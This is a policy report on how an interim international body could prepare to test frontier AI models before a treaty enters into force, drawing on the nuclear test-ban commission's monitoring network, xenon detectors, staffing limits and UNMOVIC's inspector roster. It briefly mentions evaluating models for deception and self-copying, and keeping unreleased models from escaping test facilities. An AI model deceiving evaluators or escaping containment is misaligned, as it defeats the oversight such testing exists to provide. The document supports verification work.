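# What an interim AI testing body can build to last until a treaty takes effect

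## Interim verification bodies and what they can build

An interim verification body prepares to check compliance with a treaty before the treaty binds anyone. In arms control, verification means checking by agreed methods whether the parties keep to a rule, such as listening for explosions under a nuclear test ban or inspecting plants and analysing samples under a chemical weapons ban. This requires instruments, laboratories, trained people and rules on who may enter which building, all of which take years to put together. The states that signed the nuclear test ban gave this preparatory work to an interim body in 1996, and it is still at work.

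Governments, companies and researchers have proposed an international body to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If states negotiate a treaty around such a body, it will probably take time to come into effect, and an interim organisation could prepare in the meantime. But AI models change within months, and some of what the organisation builds in its first year may be useless by the time the treaty takes effect, so its founders would need to know which parts are likely to last.

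### From signature to entry into force

A government that signs a multilateral treaty is normally only announcing that it intends to join. It must then ratify the treaty, often with its parliament's consent. The treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, only when enough states, or certain required states, have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later.

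Much of the difference comes from the entry rules. The chemical convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The test ban needs ratification by 44 particular states, which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO* reports that nine of the 44 had still not ratified it in November 2024. An AI treaty that required ratification by the few countries with leading developers would run the same risk, but without those countries there would be little to verify.

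The test-ban treaty provides for a permanent organisation, the CTBTO, which comes into being when the treaty takes effect. Its verification system has to be fully operational on that day. For this reason, according to the CTBTO in *The Preparatory Commission*, the signatories set up an interim organisation on 19 November 1996, in the usual form of a preparatory commission. It was to build 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, run a data centre provisionally, prepare for on-site inspections and press for the missing ratifications.

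The commission gets its authority from a resolution of the signatories, because a treaty that is not in force can confer none. The resolution makes it an international organisation and allows it to build and provisionally operate the monitoring system and to make agreements with the countries that host its stations. A state becomes a member just by signing the treaty. Members pay yearly contributions, and one that falls a full year behind can lose its vote. An interim body can therefore have its own money, staff and contracts before a treaty takes effect, but not the treaty's compulsory powers. The test-ban inspectors hold exercises, for example, but a state can demand a real inspection of a suspicious site only after the treaty enters into force.

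### Proposals for an international AI testing body

No AI treaty with a testing body exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025), but it creates no organisation that tests models. Political interest has grown since. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked for mandatory testing of the most capable ("frontier") models before release. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

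The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A day later, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were among the countries that had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 signatory countries according to Mills (*UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026), but joining a cooperation body is not the same as submitting models to a common tester. The next steps at the UN were an informal plenary on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. At the start of December, it was still unsettled who would hold enforcement powers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules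 for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

The proposals differ in what the body would test. Among the plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the campaign group PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Robert Trager and others would have an international organisation certify that states meet common standards. Most of the plans select models by the amount of computation used to train them, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Many would make development or release depend on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyber-attack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-copying. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the testing to the national AI safety institutes, which would examine models during development with access to their inner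 workings. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, a week after a similar statement from the rival developer Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In October about 400 scientists asked for a body that sets containment standards and keeps a register of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body would focus mainly on how securely developers confine their models.

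States could verify some AI rules without testing models. They could track sales of AI chips, look for data centres by satellite or inspect computing sites, all of which Scholefield and colleagues discuss. These methods can show who is able to train a large model but not what the finished model can do, so a treaty with rules about capabilities also needs tests.

Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She reports the standard objections: AI has uses across the economy, inspectors would find it hard to detect, private firms do much of the development, and progress is fast and uncertain. She replies that people can learn from the comparison because the two fields differ. Before anyone copies a nuclear arrangement, it is worth finding out whether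 it succeeded for reasons that do not hold for AI.

The difference in pace is probably the most important one for an interim body. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Some treaty drafters already allow for this. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the computing threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about such thresholds generally, think a review every couple of months would be more suitable.

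### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. Evaluators build a practice network with known weaknesses and give the model a goal and tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model then works as an agent, meaning it takes many steps on its own, while a program records how far it gets. The evaluators repeat the run because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, and then move on to other practice networks. The tasks and scoring rules together make up a test suite.

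A good part of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Evaluators try better instructions, better tools, more attempts and more time. If they do too little of this, a low score may understate what the model can do.

Scoring a test is easier than interpreting the score. Changes in a prompt's wording can shift results significantly, Scholefield and colleagues note, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, thinks a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be of little help to a novice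 who wants to make a weapon. Treating a failed test as evidence of safety depends on the testers having done a good job of drawing out what the model can do.

Righetti would start with the evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help, and work back to a practical test. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to provide positive evidence of safety. They concede that nobody can yet provide the ideal evidence, which would explain how a system reaches its conclusions. An interim AI body would therefore start work with its methods still in dispute.

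### Four assets and four layers of method

An asset here is something an interim body builds and hopes to hand over to the permanent organisation. The first two of the four assets to consider are trained staff and secure facilities. Trained staff can run an inspection or a test and judge the result, but their skills can fade even if they stay in their jobs. Secure facilities include monitoring stations and laboratories. For AI, they include the rooms and computers where testers can handle an unreleased model without letting it leak or escape.

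Legal habits are established practices for handling access, confidentiality, reporting and disputes, whether or not a statute requires them. One example is a developer letting a government tester examine each new model before public release (pre-deployment access) because it did so with the last one. Another is a country accepting another country's findings. Marta Ziosi and others, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, expect that a national institute may get deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction. Institutes abroad would then have to rely on its results.

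Methods, the fourth asset, have four layers. The bottom layer is what is being measured, for example a model's ability to break into a defended network without human help. The next is the procedure, which sets how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, what counts as success and who checks the record. The third is the software that carries out the procedure by setting up the practice networks, running the model and logging each step. The top layer is the individual test items, in this example the particular networks with their planted weaknesses.

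These layers will probably age at different speeds. An item may lose its value the day someone publishes the solution, because the next model may learn it in training. Software needs updating whenever developers change how their models run. A procedure can outlast many sets of items, and the question of whether a model can break into networks could stay the same for decades. The government institutes that launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed, have begun working together on some of these layers. An interim body can manage replacing outdated items, but if the procedure becomes outdated too, the body has to reopen an agreement between states.

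### Useful life and renewal

The useful life of an asset is the time during which it still supports a reliable finding without being rebuilt. For a test suite, one common end is saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the length of the wait. If an asset loses a share d of its remaining value each year, and nobody replaces the loss, the share left after W years is

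(1 − d)^W

As an illustration, if a seventh of an office's trained staff left each year and nobody hired successors, about 54% would remain after four years, the time the chemical convention took to take effect. About 1% would remain after thirty years, which is how long the test ban has waited so far. If half left each year, also an invented rate, about 6% would remain after four years.

The formula can also be used to find how quickly an asset can lose value and still last. To have half of an asset left after four years, an interim body can lose no more than about 16% of it a year; to have half left after thirty years, no more than about 2.3%. The formula assumes a steady loss, but real assets may lose their value suddenly. A test suite can be informative until one new model solves nearly all of it, and an access arrangement can work perfectly for years until a government or company withdraws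 from it.

These sums depend mostly on the assumption that nobody replaces the loss. Keeping an asset is different from keeping the ability to renew it. A testing body might own no test item older than a year and still produce reliable findings, if it keeps people who can write new items, computers to run them on and access to current models. Another body might keep its building in perfect order and have nobody left who can use it. To keep an asset at the same level, the body must replace each year what it has lost. Over thirty years, that means a little more than four complete replacements if the asset loses one seventh a year, and fifteen if it loses half.

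Someone has to pay for this upkeep, possibly for decades, under a treaty that may never take effect. Mayhew and Höfter report that members of the test-ban commission already disagree about whether to do so. Some hold that the monitoring stations are provisional and should not receive full maintenance until the treaty is in force. Others reply that neglecting the stations now would make costs considerably higher when the treaty takes effect. An AI body whose members disagreed in the same way would have less time to settle the question, because if half of what it had built were lost each year, only a quarter would remain after two years without renewal.

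## Test-ban monitoring stations since 1996

The test-ban commission's members disagree over the upkeep of the International Monitoring System, a network of stations for detecting nuclear explosions underground, underwater and in the air. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 of the 321 stations listed in the treaty, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Eight more were installed but not certified, two were under construction, five were at the contract stage, and work on 13 had not started.

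Engineers have replaced much of the network's equipment, and they had to develop automatic detectors for radioactive xenon, one of the most important signals, after the treaty had opened for signature. Physics alone therefore doesn't explain the network's long life, even though an explosion in 2026 shakes the ground in the same way as one in 1996.

### What a nuclear explosion gives off

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, sending a compressional wave (P wave) through the Earth. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and this sideways motion produces strong shear waves (S waves) as well as waves that travel along the surface.

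Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes in several ways. After an explosion, the ground should first move away from the source at every station, whereas after an earthquake it moves away at some stations and toward the source at others. An explosion also produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong P waves, so analysts compare the magnitudes they get from each type of wave. They can rule out an explosion if the source is tens of kilometres deep, because nobody can place a bomb that far down. Small events are harder to classify because their surface waves can disappear in the background noise.

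The network is to have 170 seismic stations. Another 60 record infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. An explosion in the air produces it directly, and an underground one can produce it by jolting the surface, which pushes the air above. Eleven hydroacoustic stations monitor for explosions in the oceans, where sound carries for thousands of kilometres.

Seismic stations cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) described the seismic signals from North Korea's test as consistent with a man-made explosion, but added that only airborne radioactivity could settle whether it was nuclear.

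The radioactivity comes from the fragments of split uranium or plutonium nuclei. After an explosion in the open air, many of these fragments drift on the wind as particles, and 80 radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch them. After a deep underground explosion, the rock usually traps the particles, but xenon can seep out through cracks because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. The plan is for 40 of the 80 stations to have xenon detectors as well.

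The detectors look for four radioactive forms (isotopes) of xenon. Each has a fixed half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. The table shows how much of each isotope would remain after 14 and 55 days, roughly how long xenon from two North Korean tests took to turn up at a station. The percentages leave out xenon that forms later as other fission fragments decay.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
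|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | almost none | almost none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 1.2% | almost none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 44% | 4% |

Because the isotopes decay at different rates, the mix changes predictably. If two isotopes have half-lives of a and b days, the ratio of the first to the second after t days is

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t(1/a − 1/b))

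The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m halves about every 2.7 days. A bomb makes its fission products in an instant, so the short-lived isotopes start with a large share. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, and during that time the short-lived isotopes keep decaying while the longer-lived ones build up. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, who work at the commission, describe a way to screen samples using this difference. They calculate how the isotope ratios would change from a supposed detonation, through the gas's escape and travel on the wind, to the measurement at a station. If the measured ratios do not fit, the xenon probably came from somewhere else.

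### Old records and new software

Half-lives and the behaviour of seismic waves do not change, so analysts can still interpret a recording long after the program that first processed it is out of use. The commission's data centre in Vienna holds about 30 years of data. Its staff are preparing software that compares the waveform of a new event with those of well-studied past events. Two waveforms that match closely probably come from almost the same place and a similar kind of source.

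Analysts used this kind of comparison to place a second, smaller event, which followed the 2017 test by eight and a half minutes, at about the same location and two units of magnitude lower. The CTBTO could say within days that this was not an explosion. By April 2018, after the network had detected more than 30 small aftershocks, the CTBTO understood the same recording better and thought it fitted the collapse of the cavity left by the bomb. Infrasound records may also prove more informative than anyone expected when the stations were built. *A Seismo-Acoustic Analysis of the 2017 North Korean Nuclear Test* (2018) recounts that researchers suggested in 2016 that such records could help estimate which of two events was deeper.

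The data centre has also been replacing its software. It began rebuilding its seismic and acoustic programs in earnest around the start of 2019, and in 2024 it put new software for analysing radioactivity into use. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for the human analysts. This program uses Bayesian statistics to combine prior knowledge, such as how often events occur in a region, with the day's detections and find the most probable set of events. The data centre is also processing 20 years of historical data that the Norwegian observatory NORSAR supplied for a new display.

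Xenon samples are harder to recheck because the gas decays, and a laboratory can remeasure it for only a few weeks. But each measurement leaves a digital spectrum, a count of the radiation at each energy, which better software can reanalyze years later.

Testers of AI models could do some of this with saved records. They could score an old transcript again with a better program, but they would need to run the old model again to learn what it would have done with better tools or more attempts.

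### Inventing the xenon detectors

The method of detecting noble gases is decades older than the test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity* describes the technology as having "hardly existed" at that time, which is fair only for automatic stations. American bombers collected air over Germany in 1944 to look for xenon from secret reactors. German government scientists began to monitor xenon-133 in Freiburg in the early 1970s, and in October 1980 a Swedish instrument in Stockholm measured a peak that researchers attributed to a Chinese atmospheric test two weeks earlier. For these measurements, experts had to process the gas by hand, and collecting a sample often took days. A treaty station has to collect and process gas every day, often on a remote island or in the Arctic, with nobody on site who knows the equipment well.

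The commission started the International Noble Gas Experiment in 1999 to find out whether this was possible. Groups from France, Russia, Sweden and the United States built or improved automatic systems, which then ran side by side in Freiburg until 2001. The testers injected known mixtures of xenon isotopes, and a local laboratory remeasured some of the gas. All four systems measured the activity to within about 10 to 20%. Field tests at actual stations followed and were still going on in 2018, according to *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems Acceptance Process* (Plenteda and Kalinowski, 2018).

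The field tests went less smoothly because detector coolers, gas-processing units and software kept failing. Between July 2004 and July 2008, the systems were out of action for 26% of their days in the field. One broken cooler stopped a station on the Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg, for ten months. The commission certified its first noble gas system, at Charlottesville in Virginia, on 19 August 2010, almost fourteen years after the treaty had opened for signature. The long wait helped in this respect, because if the treaty had taken effect after a little over four years, as the chemical weapons convention did, it would have started without a certified xenon detector.

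During these years the developers worked to a fixed requirement that each system detect xenon-133 at a concentration of 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre (mBq/m³) or lower, from samples taken over no more than 24 hours. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so at this concentration one xenon-133 atom decays in each cubic metre of air about every 17 minutes.

The figure goes back to an estimate of what would reach a station. An underground explosion of one kiloton, a small one by the standards of nuclear weapons, might release about 10^14 becquerels of xenon-133. By the time the gas has travelled 1,000 kilometres, the typical distance between stations, each cubic metre of air contains between 10^−14 and 10^−18 of the release. The concentration is therefore somewhere between

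10^14 × 10^−14 = 1 Bq/m³ and 10^14 × 10^−18 = 0.0001 Bq/m³, or 0.1 mBq/m³

A detector that just meets the requirement would catch the gas over most of this range but miss the most diluted plumes.

When the commission's members set the requirement in the mid-1990s, 1 mBq/m³ was about the lowest concentration anyone could detect. Within about fifteen years, the best systems could detect almost ten times less. The makers' own figures for later systems are similar. *An Instrument for Detecting Nuclear Explosions from Low Levels of Radioactive Xenon* (2013) gives detection limits for the Swedish SAUNA system of 0.3 mBq/m³ for three of the four xenon isotopes and 0.7 mBq/m³ for xenon-135. In *SPALAX NG* (2023), Cegelec Defense claims that the new French system can detect 0.2 mBq/m³ of all four isotopes with eight hours of sampling, compared with 24 hours for the older French system.

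With shorter sampling periods, analysts know more exactly when the xenon arrived and can trace the wind back to a smaller area. The latest Swedish system measures a 40-cubic-metre sample every six hours (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, *SAUNA III*, 2023), while its predecessor sampled for twelve hours at a time.

### New instruments under an old requirement

The commission could accept all these changes because it specifies how little xenon a station must be able to detect, but not which machine it must use. Certification confirms that a station meets the technical specifications and performance criteria. When equipment reaches the end of its life or becomes obsolete, the commission replaces or renovates it on a large scale, which it calls recapitalisation. If the change significantly affects the station's detection capability or data quality, the commission must revalidate the station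 by reviewing its certificate again. In 2025 it revalidated ten stations and one noble gas system.

A new type of noble gas system goes through longer testing. According to Plenteda and Kalinowski, it must first pass general acceptance tests and then run for a year under typical station conditions, delivering at least 95% of the expected data. The developers must also supply a maintenance plan, a list of spare parts and, if their detector needs new methods of analysis, prototype software. A new detector can require a different power supply or calibration, or produce files that the data centre's programs cannot read.

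New designs take years to reach certified operation. By late 2018, SAUNA III had sent test data for six months, and three other new designs, from France, Russia and the United States, were at earlier stages. By mid-2025, one new type was in certified operation at four stations, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). It was probably SAUNA III, since Karlsson (2025), reporting for the maker, counts four of these systems in the network. The commission installed five next-generation systems during 2025.

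The number of noble gas systems has hardly grown. The network had 31 at the end of 2018, 25 of them certified. Seven years later it had 32, with 26 certified, and the plan is still for 40. Much of the effort seems to have gone into replacing old systems.

An AI testing body could not spend seven years approving a new test. It might still copy the principle that member states agree on what a test must be able to detect and technical staff replace the tests as often as necessary. However, the test-ban requirement relies on a reference that nobody disputes. Testers in Freiburg could put a known amount of xenon into four competing machines and compare the readings. AI evaluators have no equally settled way to prepare a model with a known amount of an ability such as hacking, so they would find it harder to show that a new test meets an old requirement.

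### Xenon from medical isotope plants

Interpreting a xenon reading also requires knowing who else is releasing the gas. The most troublesome source is the production of medical isotopes. Hospitals use technetium-99m for scans, and manufacturers obtain it from molybdenum-99, which they make by irradiating uranium in a reactor. They then dissolve the uranium, which releases xenon. The uranium has usually spent much less time in the reactor than power-plant fuel, so the mix of xenon isotopes can look like that from a bomb.

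Civil plants and nuclear explosions also release similar quantities of radioactive xenon. A nuclear power plant releases about 10^9 becquerels a day on average, and a medical isotope plant between 10^9 and 10^13. Past underground explosions released from less than 10^9 to 10^15 becquerels in total. In the 1990s some experts thought that civil emissions would matter only near their source, but measurements later showed that gas from the largest plants could reach detectors all over the world.

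Between 2004 and 2008, the Schauinsland station took 995 samples and detected xenon-133 in all but two of them. It found all four xenon isotopes in only ten, so analysts had the full set of isotope ratios, their best means of telling a bomb from a civil source, for about 1% of the samples. More sensitive detectors should find all four more often, but they will also pick up civil xenon from further away.

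In a 2013 CTBTO article, Lassina Zerbo, soon to head the commission's secretariat, warned that emissions above the expected level were a problem. Scientists on both sides have since adopted a rule of thumb that a plant should release no more than 5 × 10^9 becquerels a day to leave the network largely undisturbed. The test-ban treaty does not require plants to follow it.

The other remedy is to measure the emissions and subtract them. Analysts can estimate how much of the xenon at a station came from a plant by using a monitor in the plant's chimney and a model of the winds. A first exercise suggested that they could do this to within 10 to 15%. Where there is no monitor, they rely on estimates of the emissions. *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS* compares an inventory of civil emissions with the 2014 readings of the network's noble gas systems. For most systems,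 the estimates of xenon-133 are of the right order of magnitude. But such an inventory needs regular revision. In 2018, for instance, production stopped at Chalk River in Canada, which had been the world's largest source. The commission operated three transportable detectors in Japan in 2025 to learn more about the background.

The argument that the physics doesn't change therefore applies only partly to xenon detection. The half-lives stay the same, but the same reading at the same station could mean something different ten years later if a plant that releases xenon has opened or closed upwind.

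### North Korea's six tests

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, while the monitoring network was still incomplete and operating provisionally. In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (2025), Pérez Campos, who directs the commission's monitoring division, lists what the network recorded. The last column gives the area to which analysts narrowed the location of each explosion.

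| Date | Magnitude | Stations installed | Stations that detected it | Area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 180 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 252 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 286 | 96 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 301 | 102 | 193 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 302 | 108 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 304 | 134 | 109 |

In 2006, with little more than half of the facilities installed, analysts narrowed the location of North Korea's nuclear test to an area of less than 1,000 square kilometres, the most that the treaty would let inspectors search. They located later tests more precisely, but new stations explain only part of the improvement because the explosions also became stronger. The test of January 2016 was slightly weaker than that of 2013, and analysts located it slightly less precisely even though the network had gained 15 stations.

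Member states had data on North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, which took place at 02:57:51 UTC, before North Korea announced it, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) reports that the first automatic detection of that month's test, at 00:30 UTC, used data from 25 seismic stations. The first automatic detection of the test a year later used 36. That test took place at 03:30:01 UTC, and member states received the first automatic analysis about an hour later. Analysts issued their own bulletin two days later, using signals from 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station.

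It was harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. In 2006 only ten of the planned 40 noble gas systems were running, all of them as part of the experiment and none near North Korea. About two weeks after that year's explosion, the system at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133. The commission's wind model had predicted that the gas would arrive there. After the 2013 test, it took about 55 days for stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia to detect xenon.

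The 2017 test was by far the largest, but the network found no radioactivity from it. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018) report that the CTBTO sent three filter samples from Ussuriysk to laboratories and examined some raised xenon levels there in mid-October. By April 2018 it had concluded that none of the radioactivity came from the test or its aftershocks. Even a sensitive detector will miss a test's radioactive gas if the rock traps it or the wind carries it elsewhere.

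The six detections are good evidence that a provisional network can produce findings that governments use. They are weaker evidence that it could catch a state trying to hide a test. North Korea exploded all six devices at one known site and announced them itself, and each was large enough for at least 22 stations to record. A much smaller explosion at an unexpected place would be harder to detect, and there has been no confirmed case on which to test the network.

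### Ageing stations and the funding gap

By 2025 the commission had more work maintaining the network than building it. In *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) sort the stations by stage of life. Only 4% were still being installed and certified, while 51% were in ordinary operation and maintenance, 9% were due for major improvement, and 36% had reached recapitalisation.

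In a questionnaire by Grobbelaar, Pérez Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, station operators reported that most of their systems had been in operation for more than 16 years. About 60% of the stations might need infrastructure work, mainly on the power supply or buildings. The operators saw the environment as the main risk and mentioned more frequent extreme weather.

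The commission has postponed many replacements by keeping equipment in use longer than its makers planned. Pérez Campos describes the resulting backlog of replacements as technical debt. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar warn that spare parts for the older equipment are becoming scarce and that stocks are low. They advise against running equipment until it breaks, because a station may then send no data for a long time. In 2025 the commission had to make 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to.

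Doury, Ketata and Kramer's *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs* divides each seismic and infrasound station into parts and gives each part a risk score to help decide what to replace first. For an infrasound sensor, the paper estimates the probability of failure from the sensor's age as a percentage of its expected lifetime. The expected damage depends on whether anyone still makes or supports the sensor and on how many others the station has. The scores help set a replacement schedule for the next 20 years.

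In 2025 the commission worked on 62 recapitalisation projects and finished 13. The network had 293 certified stations and 26 certified noble gas systems at the end of that year, so replacing them all at 13 a year would take about 25 years. This estimate is optimistic because some projects replace only part of a station, and one year may not be typical. Computers and many other components will not last 25 years, so the commission probably has to work faster to keep the backlog from growing.

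So far the effect on the data is limited. In 2024 the certified infrasound stations delivered 98% of their data and the particle stations 96%, according to the CTBTO. The figures were lower for the primary seismic stations (88%), the noble gas systems (87%) and the hydroacoustic and auxiliary seismic stations (both around 84%). Unlike the other types, auxiliary stations have to be maintained at their host countries' expense. Several developing countries have struggled with this, and donors such as the European Union and Germany have helped them.

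Members have spent the equivalent of $3.15 billion on the commission since 1997, including about $558 million for the fund for installing and upgrading stations. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar conclude that the cost of the work ahead points to "a critical funding gap", but they don't estimate its size. The United States pledged up to $25.5 million, nearly a fifth of the commission's entire budget for 2025, to rebuild one hydroacoustic station in the French Southern Territories, according to the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*. An underwater station is an extreme case, but the ordinary budget leaves little money even for cheaper ones. In late 2025 the members decided not to raise that budget for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it can buy.

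If the money does not come, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar expect the commission to rely more on voluntary help and on countries' own monitoring equipment. That would keep data coming in, but it would make the shared system more dependent on the few states that can afford their own equipment. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar also list a future lack of specialised suppliers and the loss of engineering knowledge among the main risks, and extra money alone would not solve either.

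## Trained staff on standby: the test-ban secretariat and the Iraq inspectors

The test-ban commission's secretariat in Vienna had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025, 227 of them in professional posts (CTBTO, 2025). The commission can buy new equipment for an ageing station, but it loses engineering knowledge when its specialists leave, and most of them must leave within seven years. Its analysts at least have real data to work on every day.

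The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to carry out weapons inspections in Iraq, but Iraq did not let the inspectors in until November 2002. For almost three years, UNMOVIC trained people for inspections that might never take place.

### The seven-year limit

The test-ban commission gives no permanent contracts, unlike the United Nations and many other international organisations, which give them to some staff. Under the CTBTO's *Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2023), staff get fixed-term contracts of up to three years at a time, with no right to renewal. The head of the secretariat must keep "the non-career nature of the Commission" in mind when granting these contracts.

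The limit on total service comes from a separate directive of July 1999. Abe (2007) traces its history in *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of job security at two arms control organisations. A new employee normally starts with a three-year contract and can then receive two more of two years each, for a total of seven years. Abe explains that organisations use such limits to avoid becoming too large and rigid. In a February 2026 job advertisement for its head of human resources, the CTBTO (2026) also linked its limit to staff rotation and knowledge transfer, with an emphasis on succession planning. The head of human resources would oversee this work, and the commission was running the advertisement for at least the second time.

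The limit applies to professional staff, directors and anyone else recruited internationally (about 190 people in 1999), but not to support staff hired locally in Vienna. Governments can also lend the secretariat experts free of charge, and the CTBTO offers short-term appointments of up to 729 days. Consultants may work for it for no more than 130 days in total, so bringing back a departed specialist as a consultant would provide only about six months of work.

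The commission introduced the limit after it had begun hiring, which led to a lawsuit. It started work in November 1996, adopted the limit in 1999 and decided only in 2002 that the seven years ran from its foundation. An employee who had joined in March 1997 learned in March 2003 that there would be no further contract, and took the case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international organisations. In February 2004 the tribunal accepted the limit itself but overturned the decision because the employee's contract did not mention the limit. Abe agrees with that reasoning but doubts the tribunal's view that counting earlier years was not retroactive. An interim AI body could avoid such a dispute by settling the limit before it hires anyone.

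A new organisation also hires many people at about the same time, so a fixed limit on service makes them leave at about the same time. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical weapons convention, also adopted a seven-year limit in 1999. Its director-general warned that a mass departure would destabilise it. In 2003 the member states decided to replace a seventh of the staff concerned each year and let the director-general keep some people past the limit until the end of 2008. The OPCW had to replace 40 to 50 people a year, and its personnel department's workload doubled in 2003.

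Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how the seven-year limit has affected the test-ban secretariat's work. Even if all 227 professional staff stayed for the full seven years, about 32 would leave each year, and those in post would have served three and a half years on average. Actual turnover is probably higher because some people leave early.

### Passing on knowledge in Vienna

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, who warned about the loss of engineering knowledge, work at the secretariat and know the problem first-hand, though they were giving their own view and not the commission's. The seven-year limit is one likely cause of the loss. Another could be that the engineers who designed the early instruments are retiring, wherever they work.

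Written procedures preserve some of what departing staff know. The secretariat keeps developing its operations manuals for the data centre and for on-site inspections, and experts from the member states review them, according to Mayhew and Höfter. The commission also owns whatever its employees write or invent for it, so programmers who leave cannot take the rights to their programs with them, although their successors may struggle to understand the code.

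Much of the expertise is outside the secretariat. Member states have national data centres, which receive the network's data and can analyse it. The commission trains their staff, especially in developing countries, through a support programme for technical experts and an initiative called National Data Centres for All. Its technical working group usually meets twice a year for about ten days, and most attendees are experts from national institutions. The seven-year limit does not apply to them because they work for their own governments, so some can follow the commission's work for much longer than its employees can.

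Staff at the monitoring stations also change regularly. According to a presentation by Grobbelaar and colleagues, most stations have five people helping with operation and maintenance, who rotate every three to five years (the unit is missing, but years seem likely). Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore recommend regular training.

Experience of rare events is the hardest to pass on. North Korea's last nuclear test was in September 2017, and any professional employee who was at the secretariat then would have reached the seven-year limit by September 2024. Unless the commission has made exceptions or rehired people, its present professional staff have never analysed a new nuclear explosion there. They can learn from the recordings of all six North Korean tests, and they practise the same methods on earthquakes every day.

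The experts who prepare for on-site inspections have only exercises to work on, such as one at Gyöngyös, Hungary, in June 2024, so they are more like the Iraq inspectors before November 2002.

### UNMOVIC's roster

UNMOVIC had a small core staff in New York and trained a roster of outside experts whom it could call on when inspections began. By late 2000, it had 43 core staff from 20 countries but only 23 people on the roster (UNMOVIC 2000). A year later, it had 46 professionals at headquarters and 180 experts of 36 nationalities on the roster.

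New experts took a month-long basic course. The fifth, in Switzerland, ended in March 2002 with 54 participants and brought the roster to about 230, according to UNMOVIC (2002). More than 80 people on the roster had also taken specialised courses since April 2001 to practise site inspections and particular inspection tasks. Missile experts had their own course, and some of the New York staff trained to lead inspections.

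While it waited, UNMOVIC also hired consultants to build a searchable archive, make training videos and simplify the forms on which Iraq would have to declare its activities. It sent its trained experts a newsletter, a cheap way to keep in touch with people who might otherwise not hear from it for months.

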